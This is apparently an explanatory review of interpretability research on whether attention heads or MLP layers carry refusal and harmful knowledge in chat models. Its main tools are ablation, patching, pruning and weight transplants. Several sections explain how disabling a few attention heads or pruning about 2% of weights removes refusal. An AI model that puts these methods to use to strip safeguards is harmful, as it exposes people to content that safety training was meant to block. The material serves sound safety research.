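# Which transformer components carry refusal behavior and which carry harmful knowledge

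## Transformer parts, refusal, and the ways to test where a behavior sits

Refusal is when a chat model declines a request, for example by replying "I can't help with that", sometimes with a reason. Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, which produces a base model. They then train it further on examples and preferences that include declining harmful requests, which produces an aligned model. This second stage doesn't necessarily erase what the model learned in the first, so much of the knowledge behind a harmful answer can stay in the weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) even when the model declines to state it.

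A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model needs to find it first, and a developer who publishes a model's weights needs to know how easily a stranger could switch refusal off. The candidates for carrying refusal behavior and harmful knowledge are attention heads and MLP layers, the two kinds of component that make up most of a current language model. Researchers have published evidence for both, and much of their disagreement comes from the tests they use.

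### Inside a transformer block

A transformer, the standard design for language models, handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token position it keeps a running vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as a code for the token itself and ends as the basis for predicting the next one. Each layer of the network, also called a block, changes it by addition. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, write one block as two updates:

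$$x_\ell^{\text{attn}} = x_\ell + a_\ell \qquad\qquad x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell^{\text{attn}} + m_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what that layer's attention heads add, and $m_\ell$ is what its MLP adds. Both components take a rescaled copy of the stream as input, but the equations omit the rescaling. The MLP comes second, so its input already includes what attention added. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, repeats these two steps 32 times.

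Attention heads are the only components that move information from one token position to another. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the output of a single head at position $i$ as

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The head's query-key part produces the numbers $A_{ij}$, which are never negative, add up to one, and set how much the head draws on each position up to and including the current one. The value-output part, the matrix $W_{OV}$, determines what the head copies from those positions. The two parts can differ greatly in importance. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) pushed three models towards or away from refusal by adding a vector to the residual stream. When they repeated this with every $A_{ij}$ frozen at its ordinary value, the vector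 lost only 8.83% of its effect, which means it worked through what the heads copied and depended very little on changes in $A_{ij}$.

An MLP layer works on each position separately and cannot see the others, except through what attention has already brought in. It consists of thousands of neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u w_u, \qquad n_u = g(x \cdot k_u)$$

Neuron $u$ compares the residual stream with an input pattern $k_u$, passes the result through a nonlinear function $g$ to get its activation $n_u$, and adds its output vector $w_u$, scaled by $n_u$, to the stream. Many researchers think of MLP layers as memories because each neuron pairs a pattern with a content. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" differently, for a single weight (one entry in a matrix), so its "3% of neurons" means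 3% of weights. A neuron as defined here involves thousands of weights.

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each score is a sum too (again setting the rescaling aside). We can therefore measure how much a given head or MLP layer adds to the score for "Sorry" as the first word of the reply, compared with the score for "Sure". This is the component's direct contribution. It excludes any effect the component has by changing the input of later components, which may be nearly all of an early component's effect.

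### Recognizing, refusing, knowing, producing

Suppose someone asks a chat model for a convincing phishing email. Harmfulness recognition means that information inside the model marks the request as harmful, whether or not this affects the response. Refusal means that the model declines the request. Harmful knowledge is the facts and know-how in the model's weights that a good phishing email requires. Harmful generation means that the model writes an email specific enough to use. These four may not occur together, but researchers have often treated a refusal signal inside a model as a harm signal.

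The best evidence against that reading comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025). *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction with the residual stream at the last token of the fixed template that follows it and starts the model's turn. When the model wrongly accepted a harmful request, the residual stream at the end of the instruction was close to that of other harmful requests, but at the end of the template it was close to that of harmless requests the model had accepted. So the stream seemed to separate prompts by harmfulness at the first position and, a few tokens later, by whether the model would refuse them.

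That could still be one signal that changes between the two positions. To test this causally, Zhao and colleagues extracted one direction in the residual stream at the end of the instruction and another at the end of the template. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so they needed a test other than refusal to distinguish the two. They appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to a harmless instruction and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the direction from the end of the instruction flipped the answer to "Certainly". Adding the direction from the end of the template, the refusal direction, mostly left the answer at "No", so the model was inclined to refuse a request that it still classed as harmless. *HARC* (2026), a later proposal for more robust safety training, adopts this split and computes both directions from the same 300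 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token position.

A model's knowledge of harmful content is also separable from its ability to produce that content, though the evidence here is less direct. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, disabled a very small set of weights in aligned models, which sharply reduced the models' ability to write harmful answers even when the researchers also blocked refusal. The altered models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain what was wrong with them. Explaining why malware is dangerous takes much less knowledge than writing it, so this alone does not show that the models still knew how to write it. Stronger evidence is that further training on a few harmful examples largely restored the answers, since so few examples could hardly have taught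 the models the content from scratch. The recovery was partial, however, and some restored answers had the format of harmful instructions but lacked the substance.

Harmful knowledge is the hardest of the four to measure because it can only be observed through some output. A model that fails to answer may lack the knowledge, or may have it but be unable to produce it. A refusal doesn't show whether the model has the knowledge, since a model can decline to explain something it couldn't have explained anyway.

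Attack success rate, the most common measure in this field, is the share of harmful requests that get past a model's refusal, but studies count success differently. Wei and colleagues gave a model 100 harmful instructions and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of typical refusal phrases. Orgad and colleagues used a classifier that grades each reply from 0 to 1, with high scores only for replies that both comply with the request and give specifics. Their altered models often produced incoherent text once they could no longer refuse. Phrase matching would count every such reply as a successful attack, while the classifier would score it near zero. A high attack success rate based on phrase matching therefore shows that refusal is gone, but not that the model's replies would be useful to a criminal.

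### Tests, and what each can show

A component is necessary for refusal if removing it stops the model from refusing. It is sufficient if adding it to a run that lacks refusal makes the model refuse. Neither property implies the other, and correlation with refusal implies neither.

Probing tests whether a component's activations correlate with a prompt's harmfulness. The researcher records the activations on many harmful and harmless prompts, trains a simple classifier (usually linear) to tell the two groups apart, and tests it on new prompts. High accuracy means that the activations contain information that distinguishes the groups. Ferrando and colleagues point out that this is not evidence that the model uses the information, and that a flexible enough classifier can learn the task by itself, so careful studies compare their results with those on shuffled labels. Wei and colleagues found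 that in Llama-2-7B-chat, probes on more than half of the 1,024 attention heads could separate harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of ordinary ability, removing the best-scoring heads weakened refusal consistently less than removing individual weights chosen by another criterion.

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary by disabling it and observing what breaks. The simplest version replaces the component's output with zeros, and another replaces it with its average over many prompts. Zero is not a neutral value, because later layers were never trained on a stream with that piece missing, and a model may stop refusing because it has stopped working properly. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that grade answers during training, therefore lists zero ablation as a measure of the effect of removal and reserves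 "necessity" for a gentler kind of replacement. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, an error that is at least as common. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which do little until a researcher disables the head that normally does the job. In one case it cites, backup heads restored about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head looked less than a third as important as it was.

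Patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another run. To find out how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", one can run it on "The Louvre is in", save the output of an MLP layer, insert it into the Colosseum run, and see how far the prediction moves from Rome to Paris. Everything the prompts share (the language, the grammar, the fact that the sentence is about a place) stays the same, which makes patching more precise than ablation but also means that it finds only the components that deal with the difference between the two prompts.

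The direction of the swap determines what the experiment shows. To study refusal, researchers can pair a harmful request that the model declines with a similar harmless one that it answers. Patching activations from the harmless run into the harmful one tests necessity, meaning whether refusal breaks. Patching from the harmful run into the harmless one tests sufficiency, meaning whether refusal appears. The two results need not match. A component is necessary but not sufficient if refusal also requires a second component, and sufficient but not necessary if the second could produce refusal alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, attributes the latter case to redundancy. Patching a late component can also hide the role of earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which an early head carries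 "Nobel" forward and a later neuron combines the two words. Patching in the neuron's output restores the answer by itself because that output already includes the head's contribution, even though the circuit still needs the head.

In this literature, pruning means setting selected individual weights to zero. It is a finer-grained form of ablation, and the selected weights may be scattered across heads and MLP layers. Researchers usually choose them by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the model's loss on a set of example replies, which estimates how much less likely the model would be to produce those replies if the weight were zero. A weight can score highly because it supports refusal or because it supports everything the model does. When Wei's group removed the top-scoring weights for safe replies without sparing those that ordinary tasks also need, accuracy on ordinary tasks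 fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. A model this damaged may fail to refuse simply because it can no longer form proper sentences. Careful pruning can show that weights are necessary for a behavior, but Orgad and colleagues state explicitly that it does not show the weights are sufficient, since a model collapses when all weights except the ones they identified are set to zero.

Weight transplantation adds components instead of removing them. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) paired models with the same architecture, one safety-trained and one not, and copied selected weights from the first into the second, such as all attention weights, all MLP weights, or the MLP weights of four neighboring layers. If the resulting hybrid refuses requests that the untrained-for-safety model answered, the copied weights were sufficient for refusal, but only in combination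 with the rest of that model. A transplant locates what safety training changed, so it misses any part of the refusal mechanism that existed beforehand, however much refusal depends on it. Zong and colleagues claim to have found where the relevant information is stored, but leave open how the model computes with it.

### A toy model

These tests can contradict each other without any of them being wrong, as a small example can show. Suppose a model has one attention head followed by one MLP layer, and its residual stream has two dimensions, a harm axis and a refusal axis. Both values start at 0. On a harmful request, the head adds 2 to the harm axis. The MLP multiplies that value by 1.5 and adds the result, 3, to the refusal axis. On a harmless request, the head adds nothing, so the MLP adds nothing. The model refuses whenever the final value on the refusal axis is above 1.

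A researcher who uses a probe will credit attention. Before the head acts, the stream is (0, 0) for every request, so no classifier can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Afterwards it is (2, 0) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones, which already separates them perfectly, so the MLP cannot improve the separation. (A probe on the MLP's own output would also succeed, since that output is 3 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, so the result depends on where the researcher attaches the probe.) A researcher who measures direct contribution will credit the MLP, since it supplied all 3 units on the refusal axis. A researcher who ablates components will credit both. If the head is zeroed, the MLP receives 0 and adds 0. Zeroing the MLP instead leaves the 2 units of harm in the stream, but they have no effect on the reply.

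Patching agrees with ablation here and also shows that the head's whole influence passes through the MLP. When the head's output from a harmful run is inserted into a harmless run, the MLP raises the refusal axis to 3 units and the toy model refuses. If the MLP's output is also held at its harmless value of 0, the refusal axis stays at 0. Weng and colleagues ran this double intervention on real models. With its step-by-step reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B refused 11 of 100 harmless requests before any intervention, 39 after they patched in attention updates from harmful requests, and 14 once they also restored the original updates of selected later MLP layers. Qwen3.5-9B was less like the toy model, as the same restoration removed less than a fifth of attention's effect on the refusal signal.

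The result of a transplant depends on which part of the toy model safety training changed. Suppose the base model's head already added 2 units of harm, and training only raised the MLP's multiplier from 0 to 1.5. Copying the trained MLP into the base model then produces refusal, while copying the trained head has no effect, so refusal appears to sit in the MLP. If the multiplier was instead 1.5 from the start and training taught the head to pass on the harm signal, the finished model is identical, but refusal now appears to sit in attention.

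If a second head also contributes 2 units on harmful requests, and the MLP responds to at most 2 units of harm, the harm axis stands at 4 and the MLP writes 3 units of refusal as before. Zeroing one head lowers the harm axis to 2, which is still enough for the MLP to write all 3 units. Someone who tests the heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although zeroing both removes refusal. The table gives the final value on the refusal axis in each case.

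| Intervention | One head | Two heads, MLP counts at most 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request, nothing changed | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful request, one head zeroed | 0 | 3 |
| Harmful request, all heads zeroed | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful request, MLP zeroed | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless request, one head's output patched in from a harmful run | 3 | 3 |
| Harmless request, MLP output patched in from a harmful run | 3 | 3 |

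The cap hides the effect of zeroing one head. Without it, two heads would put 4 units on the harm axis and the MLP would write 6 units of refusal. Zeroing one head would halve the refusal signal to 3 units. A researcher who measured the signal would notice the drop, but one who checked only whether the model still refused would miss it, because 3 is above the threshold of 1. With the cap, only the patch into a harmless run reveals what a single head can do. The MLP looks indispensable in both versions, but this model has no second MLP that does the same job. If it did, zeroing one of them might not reveal its role either.

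The toy model also refuses without storing any facts about phishing or any other subject. Real models contain both refusal behavior and harmful knowledge, and a test that locates one may not locate the other. The first question is whether refusal sits in attention heads, MLP layers or some combination of the two. The second is where the model stores the harmful knowledge that refusal keeps out of its answers.

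## The case that a few attention heads carry refusal

Suppose one user asks a chat model how to make a bomb and another asks how to make a pie. The model begins its reply several tokens after the word that distinguishes the two requests, and only attention can move information from that word to the position where the reply starts. Some attention heads must therefore take part in refusal. This section covers the stronger claim that a handful of heads, out of a thousand or so, account for most refusal behavior, and that disabling them removes refusal while leaving the model's other behavior largely intact.

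### Causing refusal with six heads

Early support came from patching experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model Meta released in 2023. The researchers wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests that differed only in the object to be made, and measured refusal as the model's score for "Sorry" minus its score for "Sure". They then copied activations from harmful runs into harmless ones to test whether those activations were sufficient to cause refusal. One token in the fixed template after the request carried a surprisingly strong signal. When the researchers patched the residual stream there, the model refused to explain how to make a pie. It still identified the request as being about a pie, but grouped pies with harmful and illegal items.

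Most of the signal at that token came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, and six of them stood out. Patching only those six didn't quite cause a refusal. The model warned against illegal ingredients and then started to help. When the researchers also doubled the heads' contribution, the model refused outright, and it also refused requests about quilts, teddy bears and fishing rods. The six heads were therefore sufficient only when amplified beyond their ordinary range, and the evidence for this is a set of sample replies.

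The researchers suspected that these heads mark a request as harmful and that later layers turn the mark into a refusal. Their experiments could not show whether this was right, because either of the two directions that Zhao and colleagues later separated can cause such refusals.

### Searching all 1,024 heads

Patching showed what a few heads can cause, but not whether the model needs them. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead disabled heads in Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, two chat models built on the same base model, to find those whose removal most changed the models' responses to harmful requests.

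Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,024 heads, and writing out full replies with each one disabled would have taken an estimated 850 hours on a single graphics processor. Zhou and colleagues needed about 6 hours because their score, Ships (Safety Head ImPortant Score), uses only the model's probabilities for the next token:

$$\text{Ships}(q,h) = \sum_t p(t \mid q)\,\log \frac{p(t \mid q)}{p_{-h}(t \mid q)}$$

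Here $p(t \mid q)$ is the probability that the intact model begins its reply to request $q$ with token $t$, and $p_{-h}$ is the same probability with head $h$ disabled. The score is zero if disabling the head doesn't change these probabilities. Aligned models begin nearly all their refusals in similar ways, so Zhou and colleagues interpreted a high score as a shift towards compliance.

That inference can fail. Suppose a model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, and "Sure" and "banana" 0.05 each. If disabling a head lowers "Sorry" to 0.3, the Ships score is 0.86 whether the lost 0.6 goes to "Sure" or to "banana", although in the second case the model has broken down rather than complied. Ships can therefore only identify candidate heads, and the evidence that they carry refusal has to come from the model's replies.

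For each harmful request, Zhou and colleagues disabled the highest-scoring head, let the model write up to 128 tokens, and checked the reply for typical refusal phrases, as Wei and colleagues had done. Disabling one head changes roughly 400,000 weights, or 0.006% of the model's parameters. Average attack success rose from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna. Because they chose the head separately for each request, these figures don't show that any one head matters for every request.

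To find heads that do, they needed a score for a whole dataset. They collected the final residual stream for every harmful request, used singular value decomposition to extract the main patterns in these vectors, and repeated the procedure with a head disabled. The new score is the sum of the angles between the original patterns and those found with the head disabled.

Sahara (Safety Attention Head AttRibution Algorithm) uses this score to assemble a group of heads. It disables each head in turn and selects the one whose removal changes the patterns most. With that head still disabled, it tries all the others to find the best second member, and so on, usually up to five heads. For a model with 1,024 heads, this takes about 5,000 trials, while testing every possible group of five would take about nine trillion. However, adding one head at a time can miss heads that compensate for each other,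 like the pair in the toy model.

Even so, Sahara found heads with large effects. In Llama-2-7b-chat, disabling one head, the same head for every request, raised attack success by 0.63 on one set of harmful requests, Malicious Instruct, and by 0.58 on another, JailbreakBench. Disabling three heads raised it by 0.72 and 0.68. Three heads make up about 0.018% of the weights, while Wei and colleagues' method had to modify about 5% for a similar attack success rate. When Zhou and colleagues disabled each of the 1,024 heads separately, most had a negligible effect, and the same few stood out on both sets. Accuracy on ordinary reading and reasoning tests fell only slightly, so the model still worked.

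These heads may still have other functions. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) identified 20 heads that contributed to both refusal and hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Attacks succeeded more often when the researchers patched out these heads and gave more relative weight to heads that don't support refusal.

As Zhou and colleagues disabled more heads, attack success rose up to about three heads and then tended to fall because the model began to write nonsense. They counted very short and repetitive replies as failed attacks, which prevents the crudest errors, but phrase matching still cannot distinguish a dangerous answer from a useless one. Their list of refusal phrases also includes "illegal" and "However", so a harmful answer with a disclaimer would count as a refusal.

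### Where a head looks and what it copies

All of these large effects depended on how Zhou and colleagues disabled the heads. They used two ablations, one on a head's attention weights and one on what it copies. The first gives every position up to and including the current position $i$ the same weight, $1/i$. The head's output stays at full strength but becomes an average over everything so far. The second leaves the attention weights alone and shrinks what the head copies almost to zero, which amounts to ordinary zero ablation.

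The table shows how much attack success changed after each ablation, averaged over groups of one to five heads that Zhou and colleagues selected for a whole dataset.

| Model | Harmful requests | Attention flattened | Copied content shrunk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Malicious Instruct | +0.68 | +0.02 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | JailbreakBench | +0.63 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | Malicious Instruct | +0.11 | +0.13 |
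| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | JailbreakBench | +0.33 | +0.08 |

In Llama-2-7b-chat, flattening added about 0.65 and shrinking added almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the heads contribute to safety by extracting the harmful part of the request. A flattened head spreads its attention equally, so in a 20-token prompt the word "bomb" gets only 5% of it, and the signal is lost in the average. Since flattening changes only how the head distributes its attention, that distribution must matter to refusal, at least while the head's output stays at full strength.

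The shrinking result is a problem for the view that refusal depends on these heads. If the model still refuses when a head contributes almost nothing, the head is not necessary by the usual test. Zhou and colleagues suggest that other components compensate. Flattening may work because the flattened head still sends later layers a strong signal, but one that resembles an ordinary, harmless prompt. Flattening a head could therefore switch refusal off even though the model would refuse without that head.

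The contrast between the two ablations was also much less clear outside this comparison. In Vicuna, shrinking had slightly more effect than flattening on Malicious Instruct. In Llama-2-7b-chat, when Zhou and colleagues chose heads separately for each request, shrinking raised attack success by an average of 0.22 on Malicious Instruct and 0.30 on JailbreakBench. The ten highest-scoring heads under one ablation barely overlapped with the top ten under the other, so the table may partly compare different heads.

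Cheng and colleagues found that steering towards or away from refusal works almost entirely through what heads copy. The apparent conflict with the findings above arises because their experiment tested something different. A steering vector puts the refusal signal directly into the residual stream, so no head has to find it in the prompt.

### What the heads owe to pretraining

Safety training may have had little to do with what these heads do. Zhou and colleagues replaced the aligned model's attention weights with those of the base model, from before any safety training, and left the other weights unchanged. The resulting model was about as safe as the aligned one, even though flattening a single head greatly reduces safety.

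The two results are compatible if the heads learned to pick out harmful content during pretraining. Distinguishing bombs from pies helps a model predict internet text, since different text follows each. Safety training would then only need to teach the rest of the network, which is mostly MLP layers, to respond to an existing signal. The toy model worked this way when training changed only the MLP. The explanation also fits the transplants in the opposite direction, in which Zong and colleagues copied aligned weights into unaligned models. MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as attention weights in every test on harmful requests.

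Two further observations from Zhou and colleagues support an origin in pretraining. Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna, which had the same pretraining but different fine-tuning, shared many of their highest-scoring heads. The base models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which had no safety training, also answered almost no harmful requests when the prompt included safety instructions and a few example exchanges.

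*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) provides similar evidence. It compared refusals on safety grounds with refusals for lack of knowledge and found a direction that both kinds share. In all three models tested, disabling the five heads most aligned with this direction weakened the signal along it more than disabling random heads did. Probes for one kind of refusal also transferred to the other, though more successfully one way than the other, and this pattern was already clear in the base models.

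If this is right, attention carries refusal only in the sense that the finished model may rely on certain heads to detect harmful requests. Those heads would contain little of what the model learned in safety training.

### Heads for and against refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which gives attention heads much more text to process. Two 2025 studies found that this extra text can change whether a model refuses, and traced part of the change to particular heads.

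In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen3 models, which let the user turn thinking on or off. Qwen3-4B gave harmful responses to 22.94% of the harmful requests tested with thinking on and 15.39% with it off. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 23.12% and 7.63%. Turning thinking off leaves an empty thinking section in the prompt, and they found heads in Qwen3-4B that attended most strongly to this section as the model began its reply. With thinking on, the example head they show attended instead to a template token that introduces the assistant's turn.

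Disabling these heads lowered a probe's refusal score more than disabling the same number of random heads in each layer. This supports the idea that the heads help the model refuse, but the comparison used probe scores rather than a count of actual refusals.

An empty section contains no words about the request, so these heads can only copy what earlier layers have gathered there. An experiment by Yan and colleagues suggests that those contents are easier to damage than the heads' attention to the section. After they fine-tuned the model on school mathematics problems, the heads that had most often shifted their attention did so only 0.8% less often, but the refusal score at the empty section fell by 44% in later layers.

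Other heads seem to work against refusal. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from the last layer's residual stream and applied it at every token of a model's reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the chain of thought, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which close the thinking section. Better-aligned reasoning models showed little or no drop.

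To find the cause, Yin and colleagues ran the probe on each head's output at that point separately, which measures the head's direct contribution. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the score. In two of the poorly aligned models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs), disabling about 3% of heads cut attack success rates on two test sets from 19% to 38% down to below 10%.

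Removing heads made models refuse more, which is valuable evidence because it is harder to explain as general damage. Damage could still explain it, since a classifier judged whether replies were harmful, and nonsense would count as harmless. Yin and colleagues rescaled the heads' outputs to keep the text coherent. They also disabled no more than 3% of heads when they tested replies, because larger ablations could make generation collapse.

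The probe could have learned to detect harm instead of refusal, because its training examples were refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. Its high scores during the chain of thought might mean only that the model represented the request as harmful, not that it was likely to refuse. Yin and colleagues also left MLP layers largely unexamined, so they cannot say whether the suppressing heads act alone.

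### Groups of heads in newer models

Zhou's most striking numbers come from 7-billion-parameter models released in 2023. Work on newer models also finds heads with specific roles in refusal, but those roles are spread over more heads. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) compared prompts that differed in one word and selected "detection heads", which attended more to that word when it was harmful. They separately selected "refusal heads", whose output points along the refusal direction while the model writes its reply.

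To test whether detection heads feed refusal heads, Chu and colleagues swapped only the detection heads' outputs between harmful and harmless runs in six models. In five of them, inserting outputs from the harmless run into the harmful one closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution, and the reverse swap closed 39.4% to 70.6%. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were 0.7% and 18.2%. Detection heads therefore influence refusal heads, but a large part of the signal must take another route in the first five models, and most of it must in Llama-3-8B. Chu and colleagues also found that disabling selected MLP neurons weakened the refusal heads more than disabling detection heads did.

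Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, describes a similar chain, in which a "gate" head triggers later "amplifier" heads. He tested Qwen3-8B on politically censored topics and found that the gate head attends mainly to the sensitive word. This head ranked only 292nd of 1,152 by direct contribution to the output, but disabling it weakened five of the six later heads he tested.

Human annotators who didn't know the test condition labelled Phi-4-mini's replies to harmful requests as refusals or non-refusals. The model refused 33 of 33 requests before any intervention and 32 after Frank intervened on the gate alone. Refusals fell to 30 when the intervention covered five heads in the gate's layer, and to 8 when it covered the ten strongest heads across several layers. Gemma-2-2B still refused 29 of 30 requests after the broadest intervention.

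Frank's results may differ from the earlier finding in Llama-2-7b-chat, where one head was enough to break most refusals, because of the models or because of the method. His interventions changed the heads' outputs but not their attention patterns, and in Llama-2-7b-chat, too, scaling down a single head's output had almost no effect. But his results agree with *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), which searched Qwen2.5-1.5B and found no single head that was necessary for refusal. Model size may also matter. Frank compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, up to 72 billion parameters, and the strongest single head always had less effect in the larger model.

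*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) treats concentration in a few heads as a defect and proposes training that spreads safety over more of them. Frank's ten heads are still fewer than 2% of those in Phi-4-mini, so a weaker version of the attention view holds for that model. Small groups of heads spread across layers can control whether it refuses, although MLP layers may supply much of what those heads pass on.

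## The case that MLP weights and neurons carry refusal

Researchers who attribute refusal to MLP layers make two different claims. One is that safety training stores refusal mainly in MLP weights, and the other is that a small number of MLP neurons produce refusals in the finished model. Either could be true without the other. For example, if training only changed attention so that it sent a harm signal to existing neurons, those neurons would produce refusals even though their own weights had not changed.

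### Removing weights that matter to refusal and little else

Wei and colleagues looked for weights that Llama-2-7B-chat and its 13-billion-parameter sibling need for refusal but not for ordinary tasks. They scored each weight $W_{ij}$ with SNIP, a form of the weight-times-gradient score described earlier:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\big|\,W_{ij} \cdot \nabla_{W_{ij}} \mathcal{L}(x)\,\big|$$

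Here $D$ is a set of requests with replies, $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's loss on a reply, and the gradient $\nabla_{W_{ij}} \mathcal{L}(x)$ is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, which is roughly how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The absolute value discards the direction of that change, so a weight that works against refusal can score as highly as one that supports it.

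They computed the score once on refusals of harmful requests and once on replies to ordinary instructions. They then took the top $q$% of weights for refusals, $S^s(q)$, and struck out any that were also in the top $p$% for ordinary replies, $S^u(p)$:

$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) - S^u(p)$$

In the 7B model, setting the remaining weights to zero (2.41% of the total in one case) raised attack success from 0 to 0.92. In the 13B model, setting 1.72% of the weights to zero raised it to 0.96. With less than 1% of the 7B model's weights set to zero, attack success stayed at or below 0.21 in ordinary use, but most deliberate attacks succeeded.

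Measured by phrase matching, refusal had almost vanished, but the model's average accuracy on six ordinary tests also fell from 0.58 to 0.51. Random guessing would score about 0.38, since three of the tests offer two answers and three offer four, so the model lost about a third of its margin over chance.

This result doesn't favor MLP layers, because the pruned weights came from both attention and MLP matrices. The argument for MLP layers rests on two further comparisons. The first is the probing test described earlier, in which removing the most informative heads weakened refusal less than pruning individual weights did. But even the least informative head in the 7B model separated harmful from harmless instructions with 78% accuracy. Almost all attention heads carry information about harm, so a high probe score doesn't reliably show which heads the model uses. Zhou and colleagues chose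 heads by the effect of disabling them, and disabling only three removed most refusals in the same model.

The second comparison measured how far the top 5% of weights for refusals and the top 5% for ordinary replies coincide, using the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists of 100 weights share 50, the index is 50/150, or 0.33. The index was lower in MLP layers than in attention layers, and an analysis of the main patterns in each matrix's output also found less overlap in MLP layers. Refusal is therefore easier to separate from other abilities in MLP layers, but it could still depend just as much on attention. An attention weight that helps the model read every request, harmful or not, would rank high on both lists, so the set difference would remove it no matter how much refusal depended on it.

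Nor are the high-scoring weights the only ones that matter, since fine-tuning could still remove refusal when Wei and colleagues froze them.

### Copying weights from a safer model

Transplants compare the two components more directly. Zong and colleagues used two pairs of models. In the first, the recipient was the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the donor was RealSafe-R1-7B, its safety-trained version. In the second, the recipient was Llama-3.1-8B and the donor was saferlhf_ultra_sft, a safety-tuned relative. From each of three test sets, they kept 30 harmful requests that the donor refused and the recipient answered, so an unchanged recipient starts at 0 refusals and a complete copy of the donor would reach 30. They inspected all the replies by hand.

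| Donor | Test set | All attention weights copied | All MLP weights copied | MLP weights of layers 8–11 copied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 | 7 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | SGXSTest | 2 | 17 | 3 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | AdvBench | 10 | 27 | 10 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft | TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 | 2 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft | SGXSTest | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft | AdvBench | 0 | 17 | 1 |

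MLP weights restored more refusals than attention weights in every row. In a larger test of the first pair, with 100 requests, MLP weights restored 61 refusals and attention weights restored 8.

However, the models in the first pair have about seven times as many MLP weights as attention weights, and those in the second have about four times as many. In the first pair, any four layers have about as many MLP weights as all 28 layers have attention weights. Copying the best four-layer MLP block restored 7, 3 and 10 refusals, compared with 5, 2 and 10 for the attention weights. On the larger test, it restored 13, compared with 8. MLP layers hold more of what this safety training changed, but per weight they seem to hold little more than attention does.

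That best block was layers 8–11. Zong and colleagues also ran six searches that added MLP blocks one at a time, choosing whichever restored the most refusals. This block came first in all six, though some of those results were ties or close. On SGXSTest, five of the seven blocks tied in the first pair, and no single block restored any refusals in the second, so a tie-break that counted safe answers other than refusals decided the choice. On the larger test of the first pair, layers 8–11 restored 13 refusals and layers 20–23 restored 11. Refusal appears to be somewhat concentrated in the middle of the network, with much of it spread elsewhere.

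The blocks also interact. In the first pair, refusals on TwinPrompt rose from 7 with one block to 24 with six, then fell to 19 with seven. In the second pair, refusals on SGXSTest fell from 8 with six blocks to 4 with all eight. Five of the six searches included at least one such drop. Small drops may be chance, because the models sampled their replies at random.

The second pair's results on SGXSTest are less likely to be due to chance. The donor refused all 30 prompts, but transplanting only its attention weights restored none of those refusals, and transplanting only its MLP weights restored 4. Most of the refusals apparently required both the trained attention layers and the trained MLP layers, or other weights that neither transplant included.

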